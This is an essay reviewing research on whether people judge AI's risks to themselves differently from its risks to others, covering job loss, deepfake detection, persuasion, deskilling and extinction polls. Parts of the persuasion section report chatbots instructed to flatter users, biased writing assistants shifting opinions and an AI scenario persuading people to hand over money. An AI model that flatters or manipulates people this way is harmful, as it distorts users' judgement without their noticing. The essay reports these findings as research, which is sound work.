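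Workers judged who was at risk more accurately than how large the risk was. *Job loss expectations, durable consumption and household finances* linked survey answers to administrative records and found that people predicted job loss quite well, especially when unemployment followed. Their overestimates of the risk need not come from anxiety. Harris and Hahn argued that guesses about a rare event have more room to be too high than too low, and job loss is fairly rare in any one year. Whatever the cause, these workers were not unrealistically optimistic about keeping their jobs.

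Workers were too optimistic about what would happen after they lost a job. Dickerson and Green found that employees underestimated how hard it would be to replace their job. In the study by Balleer and colleagues, unemployed people overestimated their chance of finding work within two years by about 6 percentage points. This optimism could hurt workers if AI mainly reduces hiring. A 50-year-old bookkeeper who correctly expects her firm to keep her on may still overestimate how easily she could find a similar position if it closed.

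Americans may already be losing that confidence. Poleg, who tracks the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey of consumers, finds that workers' recent anxiety comes more from doubts about finding another job than from a growing fear of losing their current one. This is consistent with what employers have been doing. However, the survey asks about job prospects in general, not AI.

These studies cover job loss of every kind, including from familiar causes such as recessions and failing firms. The risk from AI might be harder to judge because it is new. East Germans faced a comparable novelty after reunification, when they moved from a planned economy to a market one. Fitzenberger and his co-authors conclude that East Germans' expectations about job loss quickly became as accurate as those of West Germans. This is encouraging, but East German workers could see nearby factories close, whereas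 employees have much less to notice when their firm stops advertising junior positions.

### Who underrates the risk and who overrates it

Younger workers are more worried than older ones. In Gallup's August poll, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about their job becoming obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over, according to *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The poll included only 507 workers (Gallup, 2026), but a 15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

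Whether older workers are too relaxed about AI depends on how their risk is measured. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranks British workers by how exposed their jobs are to AI. People in their thirties, forties and fifties are about 7 to 8 percentile points more exposed than people in their twenties. By that measure, a worker of 50 has at least as much reason to worry as one of 25. Employment so far gives the younger worker more reason to worry. However, Gallup's younger group is broad, and most of it has seen no decline in employment. At the firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed, employment grew fastest among people aged 35 to 40, by 11%.

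Office workers seem to have noticed that AI threatens their kind of work. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened manual workers, so white-collar workers are probably not just repeating an old fear. In the US, the share of college graduates who worried about their job becoming obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Among workers without a degree, it stayed at 24%. Makridis also found more fear of displacement in occupations where language models can do more of the tasks.

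Low earners were twice as likely as high earners to tell Ipsos that AI would replace their job, and 46% of graduates expected AI to improve theirs, compared with 19% of workers with a high-school education. Low earners may overestimate their risk, since many do physical or personal work that a language model cannot do. Or they may know that their employer would sooner replace them than retrain them, and that they have no savings to fall back on. Well-paid people in exposed jobs are more likely to be retrained and to have savings, but they also have more to lose if they overestimate this protection.

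Feeling valued could lead to the same mistake. Frequent users of AI were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that technology would eliminate their job within five years, but the difference was much smaller among those who felt that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Makridis recommends better management to reduce this fear. A considerate employer may be slower to dismiss people, in which case the reassurance is sound. But an employer's kindness does not change what the software can do or what a competitor charges, and an employee who treats it as evidence about either could underestimate the risk of losing their job.

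### AI researchers on their own occupation

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers, who should be best placed to judge, when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), gave even odds for truck driving by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053. The researchers expected machines to take longer to match them at their own occupation than at any of these.

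Researchers predicted that AI would take over their own occupation last. That forecast has not failed yet, since AI has not taken over their work, but the predicted order already looks doubtful because several of the best-funded companies in the world are trying to automate that work first.

Besides vanity, the researchers' forecasts may reflect how much better they know their own work than other people's. They know the difficult parts of research, such as deciding which odd result deserves another week, but may know surgery mainly from television. Surgeons might well have predicted that research would be automated first and surgery last. The researchers were also too cautious about some tasks unrelated to their own careers. They gave even odds that a machine could write a good high-school essay by 2026, and chatbots could do so by 2023. Part of their mistake was therefore to underestimate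 AI in general, like the German bank clerk who underestimates computers everywhere.

### How the three views fared

Researchers have found that people overestimate their risk of job loss in general, which is the opposite of what would be expected if they underrated their own risk to feel safe. Perceived control explains the findings better. A worker can do little about her employer's decision to close a department, but finding the next job seems to depend on her own effort, and both employees and unemployed people are too optimistic about finding one. The German results on automation also support the view that people underrate their exposure, even after an expert corrects them. The results do not show why, and doubts about what computers can do would explain them nearly as well as people's overconfidence in themselves.

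If the gap is a statistical effect or reflects accurate judgment, most people who feel safe should turn out to be safe, and so far they have. Much of the 52-point difference in Gallup's polls disappears when the questions are more alike, and the rest could exist without anyone being wrong. But this view is harder to defend for the workers at highest risk. In the earlier example of 80 safer workers and 20 in routine jobs, everyone could be right only because the 20 knew their jobs were at risk. Lergetporer and colleagues found that people in highly automatable occupations mostly did not know this about their own jobs.

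If people judge themselves and society from different information, those who see more of AI at work should worry more about their own job. Makridis found this among frequent users, with more recent data than Ford had for his translation rate, and the jump in graduates' worry after ChatGPT is consistent with it. This explanation also implies that people should worry less about places they know well. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) reports that workers thought particular new technologies were likely to displace jobs, but were neutral about displacement in their own community and about their own job security. A motive to protect one's self-image would not obviously explain calm about the neighbours' jobs, although the Polish survey suggests that people may also like to think of their home town as safe.

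First-hand knowledge is a limited guide, though. German clerks knew their daily tasks better than any expert did and still misjudged how exposed those tasks were, because that depended partly on what machines could do. Workers also have a good view of whether their firm is dismissing people but a poor view of whether it, or any other firm, is still hiring. An experienced accountant who reports in 2026 that AI has not hurt her is probably telling the truth, but she may not learn how much the market for accountants has changed until she next applies for a job.

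## Knowledge and judgement: whether people see AI's effects on themselves

Epistemic harm, meaning damage to people's ability to know what is true or to think for themselves, allows the most direct test of unrealistic optimism about AI. Researchers can ask people how well they spot fakes, resist a chatbot's arguments or work without its help, and then measure how well they do. Testing whether someone recognises a fake photograph can take half an hour, whereas a worker may wait years to learn whether she misjudged the risk to her job. If researchers also ask how well other people would do, they can find out whether a self–other gap comes from misjudging oneself or misjudging others.

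Surveys about thinking show much the same pattern as surveys about jobs. In May 2026, Elon University surveyed 1,505 American adults, 1,163 of whom used large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 55% of the adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. Yet 42% of users said AI had improved their own critical thinking, and only 8% said AI had made it worse.

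These answers are compatible because the question about people in general concerned the future, while the one about users' own thinking concerned AI's effects so far. Nobody asked non-users about their own thinking, so the 8% excludes anyone who avoids chatbots for fear of harming their mind.

In the same survey, 39% of users also said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they were lazy or took easy shortcuts at least some of the time. At least 31% of users therefore reported growing dependence but did not say that AI had worsened their critical thinking. Some of them may believe they have learned more from AI than they have lost by relying on it. Others may have noticed their dependence but no harm from it yet.

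### The third-person effect

In 1983, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, the expectation that a message will sway "them" but not "me" or "you". The term also covers actions that follow from this belief, such as supporting restrictions on the medium. Researchers have looked for this response in attitudes to regulating ChatGPT.

People seem to play down their susceptibility only when admitting it would be embarrassing. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, note that people understate how much fake news affects them but overstate how receptive they are to worthier material such as educational content. That could help explain the Elon results. Users may be readier to say that AI has sharpened their thinking than to admit that it has dulled it, because the admission would make them look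 gullible.

Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *Support for deepfake regulation*, looked for the effect with deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI). In September 2023 they asked 1,361 Swiss residents how much deepfakes influenced their own opinions and those of the Swiss population. Respondents rated the influence at 3.53 on average for themselves and 4.70 for the population, a large difference of 0.77 standard deviations.

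However, the question compares one person with a whole country, so some of the difference may be a personal–societal gap. A voter could think that a deepfake would sway one person in twenty, and that his own risk is average, but still rate its influence on the population as high, because swaying one voter in twenty can decide a referendum.

*Cognitive load, emotional asymmetry, and the third-person effect* (2026) applies Davison's idea to AI-generated health misinformation in Taiwan, where nearly everyone uses the messaging app LINE and claims are easy to forward but hard to check. Health is a useful subject because a false belief about a treatment can hurt the person who holds it, while one about a politician mostly matters when many people share it.

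Altay and Acerbi suggest instead that people are alarmed about misinformation because they think too little of others. In February 2022 they asked about 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that they and others could recognise false or misleading news. British respondents gave themselves 5.1, their friends and family 4.2 and people in general 3.5. The American figures were almost the same. Across both countries, 77% considered people in general more vulnerable than themselves, and 18% considered themselves more vulnerable.

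The wider this gap, the more dangerous people thought misinformation was, with correlations of 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. Worry correlated more strongly with a low opinion of strangers' ability (0.26 and 0.30) than with a high opinion of one's own (0.14 and 0.16). Altay and Acerbi think this low opinion is partly unjustified, because people usually do well in survey tests on fake news and mostly avoid the sources that publish it. They add that many of the 77% may be right about themselves. The typical respondent had a university degree, so the sample may well have been better than average at judging news.

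This is a good reason not to treat the third-person effect as proof of vanity. But the evidence on people's skill predates ChatGPT, so it is less reassuring about AI. A reader who dismisses an implausible headline from an unknown website may still believe a realistic video. The correlations are also modest, and they could arise because fear of misinformation leads people to think less of others' judgement.

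In a second pair of surveys, Altay and Acerbi found that people who worried more about misinformation were also more willing to share alarming headlines about it. If they share them, their friends will read that the public is easily fooled and hear little about the people who ignored a fake. Under Tyler and Cook's hypothesis, people would then become more concerned about society, with little change in how vulnerable they feel themselves.

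### Spotting what AI has made

People can be quite good at recognising AI-made faces, and they have some idea of how good they are. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a test that 1,667 adults aged 20 to 69 took. After four practice trials, each person judged 20 portraits, half real photographs and half made by AI in July 2025. They got 85% right on average. Their confidence in their ability correlated with their accuracy at 0.38, so more confident people tended to do better, with many exceptions.

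The correlation is evidence that people know something about their own ability, but it can't show whether they were too confident on the whole. Everyone could overestimate their score by 10 points and still rank themselves correctly. Many comparisons with other people would also have been correct. People in their twenties got 88.5% right and people in their sixties got 65.9%, so a typical 25-year-old has good reason to think he is harder to fool than a typical 65-year-old, at least with portraits. The overall average is high partly because young people dominated the sample. It would have been about 79% if all five age groups had been the same size.

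Individuals also differ widely in skill. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants could view as many images as they liked. Of those who viewed at least ten, 34% classified at least nine of the first ten correctly, compared with the roughly 1% who would have done so by guessing. About a third of such a group could therefore truthfully call themselves excellent.

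Other tests have produced much worse results. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants recognised 58% of AI-made images of everyday scenes and 40% of those showing more unusual scenes. They did much better with real photographs, which suggests that they called an image real unless something looked wrong. Kim and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that put people's accuracy with deepfakes close to chance. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study by Frank and colleagues across several countries, in which people often did no better than chance with images, audio or text. It also cites research by Labajová that found a pronounced gap between people's perceived and actual ability to recognise AI-generated content on social media.

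Labajová's result is direct evidence that participants misjudged themselves. The low scores in the other tests show this only if participants expected to do better, because someone who says "I can't tell any more" and then scores 50% has judged their own ability correctly.

People can even be less accurate when they feel more confident. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants saw pairs of texts, chose the one a person had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Among those who received no feedback, each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13%, after the researchers allowed for other factors such as which text seemed more readable. The odds of a correct answer at the highest confidence rating were therefore less than half those at the lowest. Participants who received feedback were about as confident on average. The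 two groups performed similarly when they were unsure, so feedback seems to have helped mainly when people felt sure.

The likely reason is that participants had the wrong idea of what AI writing looks like. They were far more likely to be right when the human text was more readable than the AI text. If they expected AI to write clumsily, a polished AI text would have made them sure that a person had written it. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the published version of the study, reports that participants' general attitudes to AI did not systematically predict their skill.

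These tests compare people's confidence with their own accuracy, but do not measure whether people think they are better than others. In three studies of deepfakes in the US and Singapore, people thought they were less influenced by deepfakes than others were and better at recognising them. Participants in the third study also took a detection test, and the size of the gap they saw between themselves and others did not predict their scores. Many must therefore have misjudged their standing, though the result does not show whether they overrated themselves or underrated others.

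*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people become overconfident because they remember the fakes they caught and never learn about the ones that fooled them. This could also produce a self–other gap without any vanity. A woman who sees her uncle share a fake photograph of a flood knows that he was fooled, but she cannot know which fakes she still believes, because she would stop believing them if she did. Over time she learns of many mistakes by other people and almost none of her own. People usually know more about their own jobs than about other people's, but their first-hand knowledge of fakes leaves out the ones that fooled them.

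### Whether people notice being persuaded

In text conversations, AI persuades people more effectively than human experts do (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). An ideal experiment on unrealistic optimism would ask people to predict how much a chatbot would change their own opinions and someone else's, and then test it on both. Most experiments instead ask participants afterwards what they thought of the chatbot, and compare their answers with how much their opinions changed.

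Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, had 2,582 people write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some used an AI assistant whose sentence completions favoured one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the favoured side on a five-point scale than people who did not. This included people who accepted none of the suggestions. Yet about three quarters of those who wrote with AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

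Most of these writers failed to see a bias that was affecting them. This nearly shows that they misjudged AI's effect on themselves, but a writer can think a suggestion is balanced without thinking that it had no influence. Some participants will have agreed with the assistant from the start, and anyone whose opinion had just moved towards its position would naturally find that position more reasonable. The finding also concerns only the writers, so it does not show a self–other gap.

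After people talked with a chatbot, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) asked them how much closer their opinions and the chatbot's had become. They noticed some convergence, but much less than the researchers had measured. This is weaker evidence about whether people notice AI's effects on themselves, because opinions can also converge when the chatbot's change. Chatbots tend to shift towards their users' views, so participants may have overlooked the chatbot's changes more than their own.

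People can also come to trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency of AI to flatter and agree with users. Some participants saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and considered it less objective than participants who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make amends.

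Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the third-person effect as one explanation. Someone can accept that chatbots flatter people and still assume that this one agrees with them because they are right. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the contrast they report is less sharp than their title suggests. The banner lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the wording. Only the fall in objectivity ratings was statistically significant, but the two effects are nearly the same size, so the experiment does not rule out a small effect on how people judged themselves.

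In politics, people's impressions of a chatbot's influence seem to match its actual influence more closely. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment testing whether ChatGPT could change the minds of 2,144 Americans who held views on economic policy that most economists reject. Participants who first read that ChatGPT was biased towards the opposing party changed their views less. An earlier version, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), reports that the group with the strongest warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations. These are group averages, so they do not show that the people who felt unpersuaded were the ones whose views had not changed. In two studies with 3,208 people, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political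 persuasion* (2026), even a general warning that AI can be persuasive offered some protection.

People may resist influence more readily when they suspect someone is arguing against them than when they are enjoying a compliment. If so, someone who successfully argues with a chatbot about taxes may wrongly conclude that it has little influence on him when he asks for advice about his marriage.

Knowing about AI may not protect people from being persuaded by it. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports on an experiment in which politically biased chatbots changed how people would divide a public budget. Participants who said they knew more about AI were swayed slightly less, but recognising the bias did not prevent the effect. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people's ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict whether an AI persuaded them. Understanding the technology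 may therefore give a programmer little reason to feel safe from manipulation.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* also gives a reason not to overestimate how gullible other people are. In one of its scenarios, an AI tried to persuade participants to hand over money. It succeeded with 32% of those who had received no training, whereas OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% in the same scenario when another AI played the target. Predictions of public gullibility can therefore be too high even when they come from a simulation rather than from people's flattering views of themselves.

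### Learning and skill

People make the clearest errors about themselves when they judge work they have done with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law-school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. The participants solved about 13, three more than people in an earlier study had solved without AI, but they thought they had solved about 17. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, even though they paid participants for judging their performance accurately. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately.

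These people benefited from AI but were wrong about how well they had done. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. A quick, fluent answer removes the feeling of difficulty that usually prompts people to check their work, and they then mistake the machine's knowledge for their own. However, the error is in how they judge their own performance, not in how they compare themselves with others.

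Failing to notice that one is losing a skill matters more than misjudging one's score on a logic test. Fernandes and colleagues cite research by Bastani and others in which students who used ChatGPT did 48% better in maths practice but 17% worse in a later exam than students who had practised without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a further finding that students who had practised with unrestricted AI did not recognise the decline in their unaided exam performance. They sat the exam themselves, but they could not see how they would have done if they had practised without the chatbot.

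*Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) found something similar among computing students past the introductory level. Generative AI raised their confidence in their learning more than one of the alternatives did, but it led to the worst quiz results of the three kinds of support. After trying all three, the students seemed to prefer the alternative that had raised their confidence less for most aspects of the task, so they were not entirely deceived.

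Over three studies, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people underestimated how often they would choose to use AI and overestimated the time and effort it would save them. They expected AI to save time on the simplest tasks, but it slowed them down. These errors are at the group level, because the researchers compared average predictions with average behaviour.

Experience does not always correct such errors. In a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but the experiment still shows that professionals can misjudge whether a tool has saved them time, even after using it.

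Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked about other people as well, so their study is the most informative about the self–other gap. In spring 2025 they gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the US, up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and a week later everyone took a test without it. Students then estimated their own and other students' scores, and what those scores would have been if the rule on AI had been reversed. The table shows how many percentage points they thought AI had added or would have added.

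| | Effect on own score | Effect on other students' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by students who could not use AI | +25.5 | +14.2 |
| Predicted by students who could use AI | +3.0 | +11.2 |
| Measured average effect | +3.9 | +3.9 |

Students who could use AI predicted its effect on themselves almost exactly, but were far off about other students. Students who could not use it were wrong about both, and more wrong about themselves. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 8 points, but both groups' predictions about other students fall outside that range.

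The pattern fits the view that people judge themselves and others from different information. Access to AI lowered students' estimates of its effect on themselves by 22.5 points, but their estimates of its effect on others by only 3. Tyler and Cook would expect this, because a student who uses ChatGPT for half an hour finds out something about her own learning and very little about her classmates'. Contractor and Reyes assigned access at random, so differences between people who choose to use AI and people who don't cannot explain the result.

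Pride could explain the same numbers, however. Students without AI may have liked the idea that they would have done much better with it, and students with AI may have preferred to credit themselves for their score. But both groups thought they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly when the true average was 51%, which fits less well with a general wish to look good. The people in Fernandes's study, by contrast, overrated their performance. The Middlebury students were taking a test without AI on a difficult subject they had studied for half an hour a week earlier, and may have been well aware of what they had forgotten.

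AI helped the average Middlebury student, so the experiment does not show how people judge harm to themselves. There were signs of harm among the students who had AI do the work for them, about 9% of those who used it. Graders rated their first essays far above those of students without AI, but their advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. Contractor and Reyes do not report separately what these students believed about their own learning, and the group is too small for firm conclusions.

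*Other People's Problems*, presented to the American Sociological Association in August 2026, deals directly with harm. The researchers ask people who work in music how much AI threatens their own jobs and their colleagues', and undergraduates how much it threatens their own academic skills and their peers'. They expect both groups to see themselves as less at risk than the people around them. They were still collecting data when they submitted their abstract, and reported only preliminary support for this. Colleagues and classmates make a fairer comparison than society as a whole, but the abstract describes only surveys, with no test of the students' skills.

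## Extinction: what personal invulnerability can mean when everyone shares one fate

A bookkeeper can keep her job while her colleagues lose theirs, and a student can spot a fake photograph that fools his classmates. But if AI caused human extinction, each person's chance of dying in it would be the chance that it happened during their lifetime. Nobody alive at the time would be safer than anyone else, so comparative optimism about extinction is inconsistent.

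Age is a partial exception. A man of 80 is less likely than a man of 20 to be alive in 2060, so he can correctly rate his risk of dying in an extinction as lower than the average adult's. Psychologists usually control for this by asking people to compare themselves with others of the same age and sex, but health still makes a small difference. AI is slightly less likely to kill a heavy smoker than other men of his age, because smoking may kill him first. Optimism about everyday dangers should therefore make people rate their risk of dying in an extinction as higher, since anyone who expects to avoid cancer and heart attacks should also expect to be alive when later disasters happen.

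The argument holds only for events that kill everyone, and survey questions often cover broader outcomes. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers again in 2023, they asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Disempowered people could still be alive, and some might live far better than others, so a researcher could expect to do well in such a world without contradicting himself. Humanity could also die out through falling birth rates without anyone dying early.

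Someone who accepts that AI could wipe out humanity may still feel safe for several reasons. She may think the event very unlikely, or expect to die of something else before it happens. She may picture a catastrophe that kills most people and expect to be among the survivors. Or she may believe that humanity is in danger without connecting this to her own death. The first two beliefs can be correct for almost everyone. Only a few people can be right that they would survive, and nobody can be if the event is extinction. Failing to connect humanity's extinction with one's own death is a mistake whatever the true risk is.

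### Dying of something else first

Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100, and that the risk is the same in every year from 2026. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving all 74 years. Its chance of surviving any single year is the 74th root of 0.9, or about 99.86%, so the yearly risk is about 0.14%. For a person who would otherwise live another *n* years (up to 74), the chance of dying in the extinction is:

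1 − 0.9^(n/74)

This gives about 3.5% for someone with 25 years to live and about 8% for someone with 60. A woman in her early sixties could therefore correctly put humanity's risk at 10% and her own at 3.5%.

The timing of the danger determines how much lower the personal figure should be. The table keeps the total risk at 10% but spreads it over different periods, again with the same risk in each year of the period.

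| Period of risk | 10 years left to live | 25 years | 40 years | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2100 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| 2026 to 2046 | 5.1% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2060 to 2100 | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

People who expect the danger to come within 20 years have little reason to rate their own risk lower than society's, unless they are old or ill. People who think it is at least 35 years away may have a very good reason to, because they could die of something else first.

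In the Polish survey, a gap between respondents and the average citizen had to include some error. But if a pollster asked the same people how likely human extinction is by 2100 and how likely they are to die in it, the average answer to the second question should be lower even if everyone reasoned perfectly.

Pollsters could remove most of this legitimate gap by asking about a period that most respondents will live through. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which participants used a slider from 0% to 100% to show how likely AI was to lead to human extinction "in the next decade or two". However, the next question was about extinction's impact on society, and the survey had no matching question about the participant's own risk.

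No survey seems to have asked the same people for both the probability of an AI catastrophe and their own probability of dying in it. Researchers could use such a survey to detect a mistake before the outcome is known, which they cannot do with forecasts about jobs. Suppose a 40-year-old woman puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 20%, and her chance of otherwise living until then is 90%. Unless the two are related in some unusual way, her own chance of dying in the extinction must be between 18% and 20%. If she answers 5%, her beliefs contradict each other, whatever the true risk of extinction is.

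The psychologist Matthew Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime consider global risks, including AI, more severe and fear them more. About one in three Americans regards the apocalypse as "personal and imminent", while for most people it feels distant. The difference in fear would make sense if many people are calm about the end of the world because they think it will come after they die. But fear could also lead to the belief, since people who are already frightened of AI or climate change have a reason to expect the end sooner. Belief in an imminent apocalypse can also be religious, in which case we can infer little from it about how people judge technology.

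### How likely people think extinction is

In September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In another poll that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

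Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be concerned, because the loss would be so great, so these figures do not show that most people expect it. The share who seem alarmed falls sharply when people are asked what will happen instead of what could. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and personal privacy* reports on one such question, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives results from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the US magazine The Argument.

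| What Americans said in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity (The Express Tribune) | About two-thirds |
| They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% |

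YouGov's question drew 32 points less concern than Quinnipiac's, even though it covers every technology, including nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, rather than AI alone. This suggests that the wording matters a great deal.

Quinnipiac also found that 53% of respondents said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That is 20 points below the share concerned about human survival, but the two questions are about different things. A person could consistently expect AI to help with her daily work and eventually to kill her, so the difference is not clear evidence of a personal–societal gap.

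Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found less alarm in an earlier survey of attitudes to "p(doom)", which *P(doom) versus AI optimism* defines as the probability that AI will take over the world. In PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, they conclude that extremely negative views were not the norm in their representative online sample of Americans. Respondents were generally positive about AI's impact on their own lives and on society, although lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of its large-scale effects.

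This contradicts the Quinnipiac result less directly than it seems to, because a person can like AI on the whole, think a takeover unlikely and still be somewhat concerned about human survival. Because the two surveys asked different questions, we can't tell how much opinion changed between them. Guingrich and Graziano's conclusion suggests that people can feel safe from AI without feeling safer than others, because they think AI is fairly safe for everyone.

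*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) gives more detailed evidence that people consider extinction less likely than AI's other harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some participants read five news headlines and summaries about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

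In the last experiment, 4,800 Americans rated on a scale from 1 to 10 how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. They considered existential risks significantly less likely than immediate ones, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. The likelihood ratings for both kinds of risk covered the same ten years, so people can hardly have rated existential risks lower because they expected to die first.

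The headlines about existential risk modestly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce the result.

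None of these polls and experiments can show that people who think extinction unlikely are wrong. Even specialists disagree widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very large figures. Before the Harvard event, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%, but these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. A person who says 1% may be too optimistic about AI, but she is optimistic about everyone's future, not just her own.

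### Expecting to be among the survivors

Nuclear war is the closest comparison to extinction for which pollsters have asked people about their own fate. The comparison is imperfect because even a very large nuclear war could leave survivors, and people in some places would be much safer than people elsewhere.

Location alone can justify seeing a greater risk to society than to oneself. AP-NORC's *Concerns about nuclear weapons* (2022) reports that in a poll taken weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, three-quarters of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that Russia would target the US with nuclear weapons, while 57% were at least somewhat concerned about an attack where they lived. A man in a small town far from any city or military base could reasonably worry about the first and not the second. The same reasoning would not apply to human extinction caused by AI, because he would die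 wherever he lived.

People do not generally think they would survive a nuclear war. Several months after the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Gallup asked Americans how likely they were to survive an all-out nuclear war. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that 52% called their chances poor, 37% said they were "just 50-50", and only 5% said they were very good. These answers don't suggest a sense of invulnerability, but Gallup did not ask how many other people would survive. Someone who expected 80% of Americans to die but gave themselves an even chance would have been quite optimistic about their own survival.

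In a 2015 poll, Americans did compare their own prospects with other people's, though in an unspecified apocalypse. YouGov's *Republicans are particularly confident in their ability to survive an apocalypse* reports that 32% thought they would live longer than most people in their community, 42% thought they would live about as long, and 11% thought they would die early on. Among Republicans, 43% expected to outlive most of their community, compared with 22% of Democrats.

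This is comparative optimism about a catastrophe, and some of it is probably mistaken, since about as many people should die sooner than the typical neighbour as later. But the wording of the answers may exaggerate the imbalance. "Dying early on" sounds more extreme than living a little less long than most, so some mildly pessimistic people may have chosen the middle answer. Some of the optimists will also have been right, because a healthy farmer with a well and a full barn has better prospects than an office worker in a tower block.

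People can expect to outlive others and still expect to die soon. When YouGov asked Americans in February 2020 how long they would last in an apocalypse, 42% thought they would survive a week or more, 15% almost a week, and 29% a few days. If opinion was similar in the two years, many people rated their chances above their neighbours' and still thought they would be dead within days.

Perceived control could explain why people expect to outlive others in an apocalypse. They can store food, learn first aid or move to the country, and they know more about their own preparations than about other people's. Similarly, during the pandemic, people thought they were less likely than their peers to be infected, but not less likely to die once infected. Whether people feel this control over an AI catastrophe depends on what they imagine. Those who picture a war against robots, as in many films, may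 imagine themselves hiding in the woods, but no preparation would help against an engineered disease that nobody survives.

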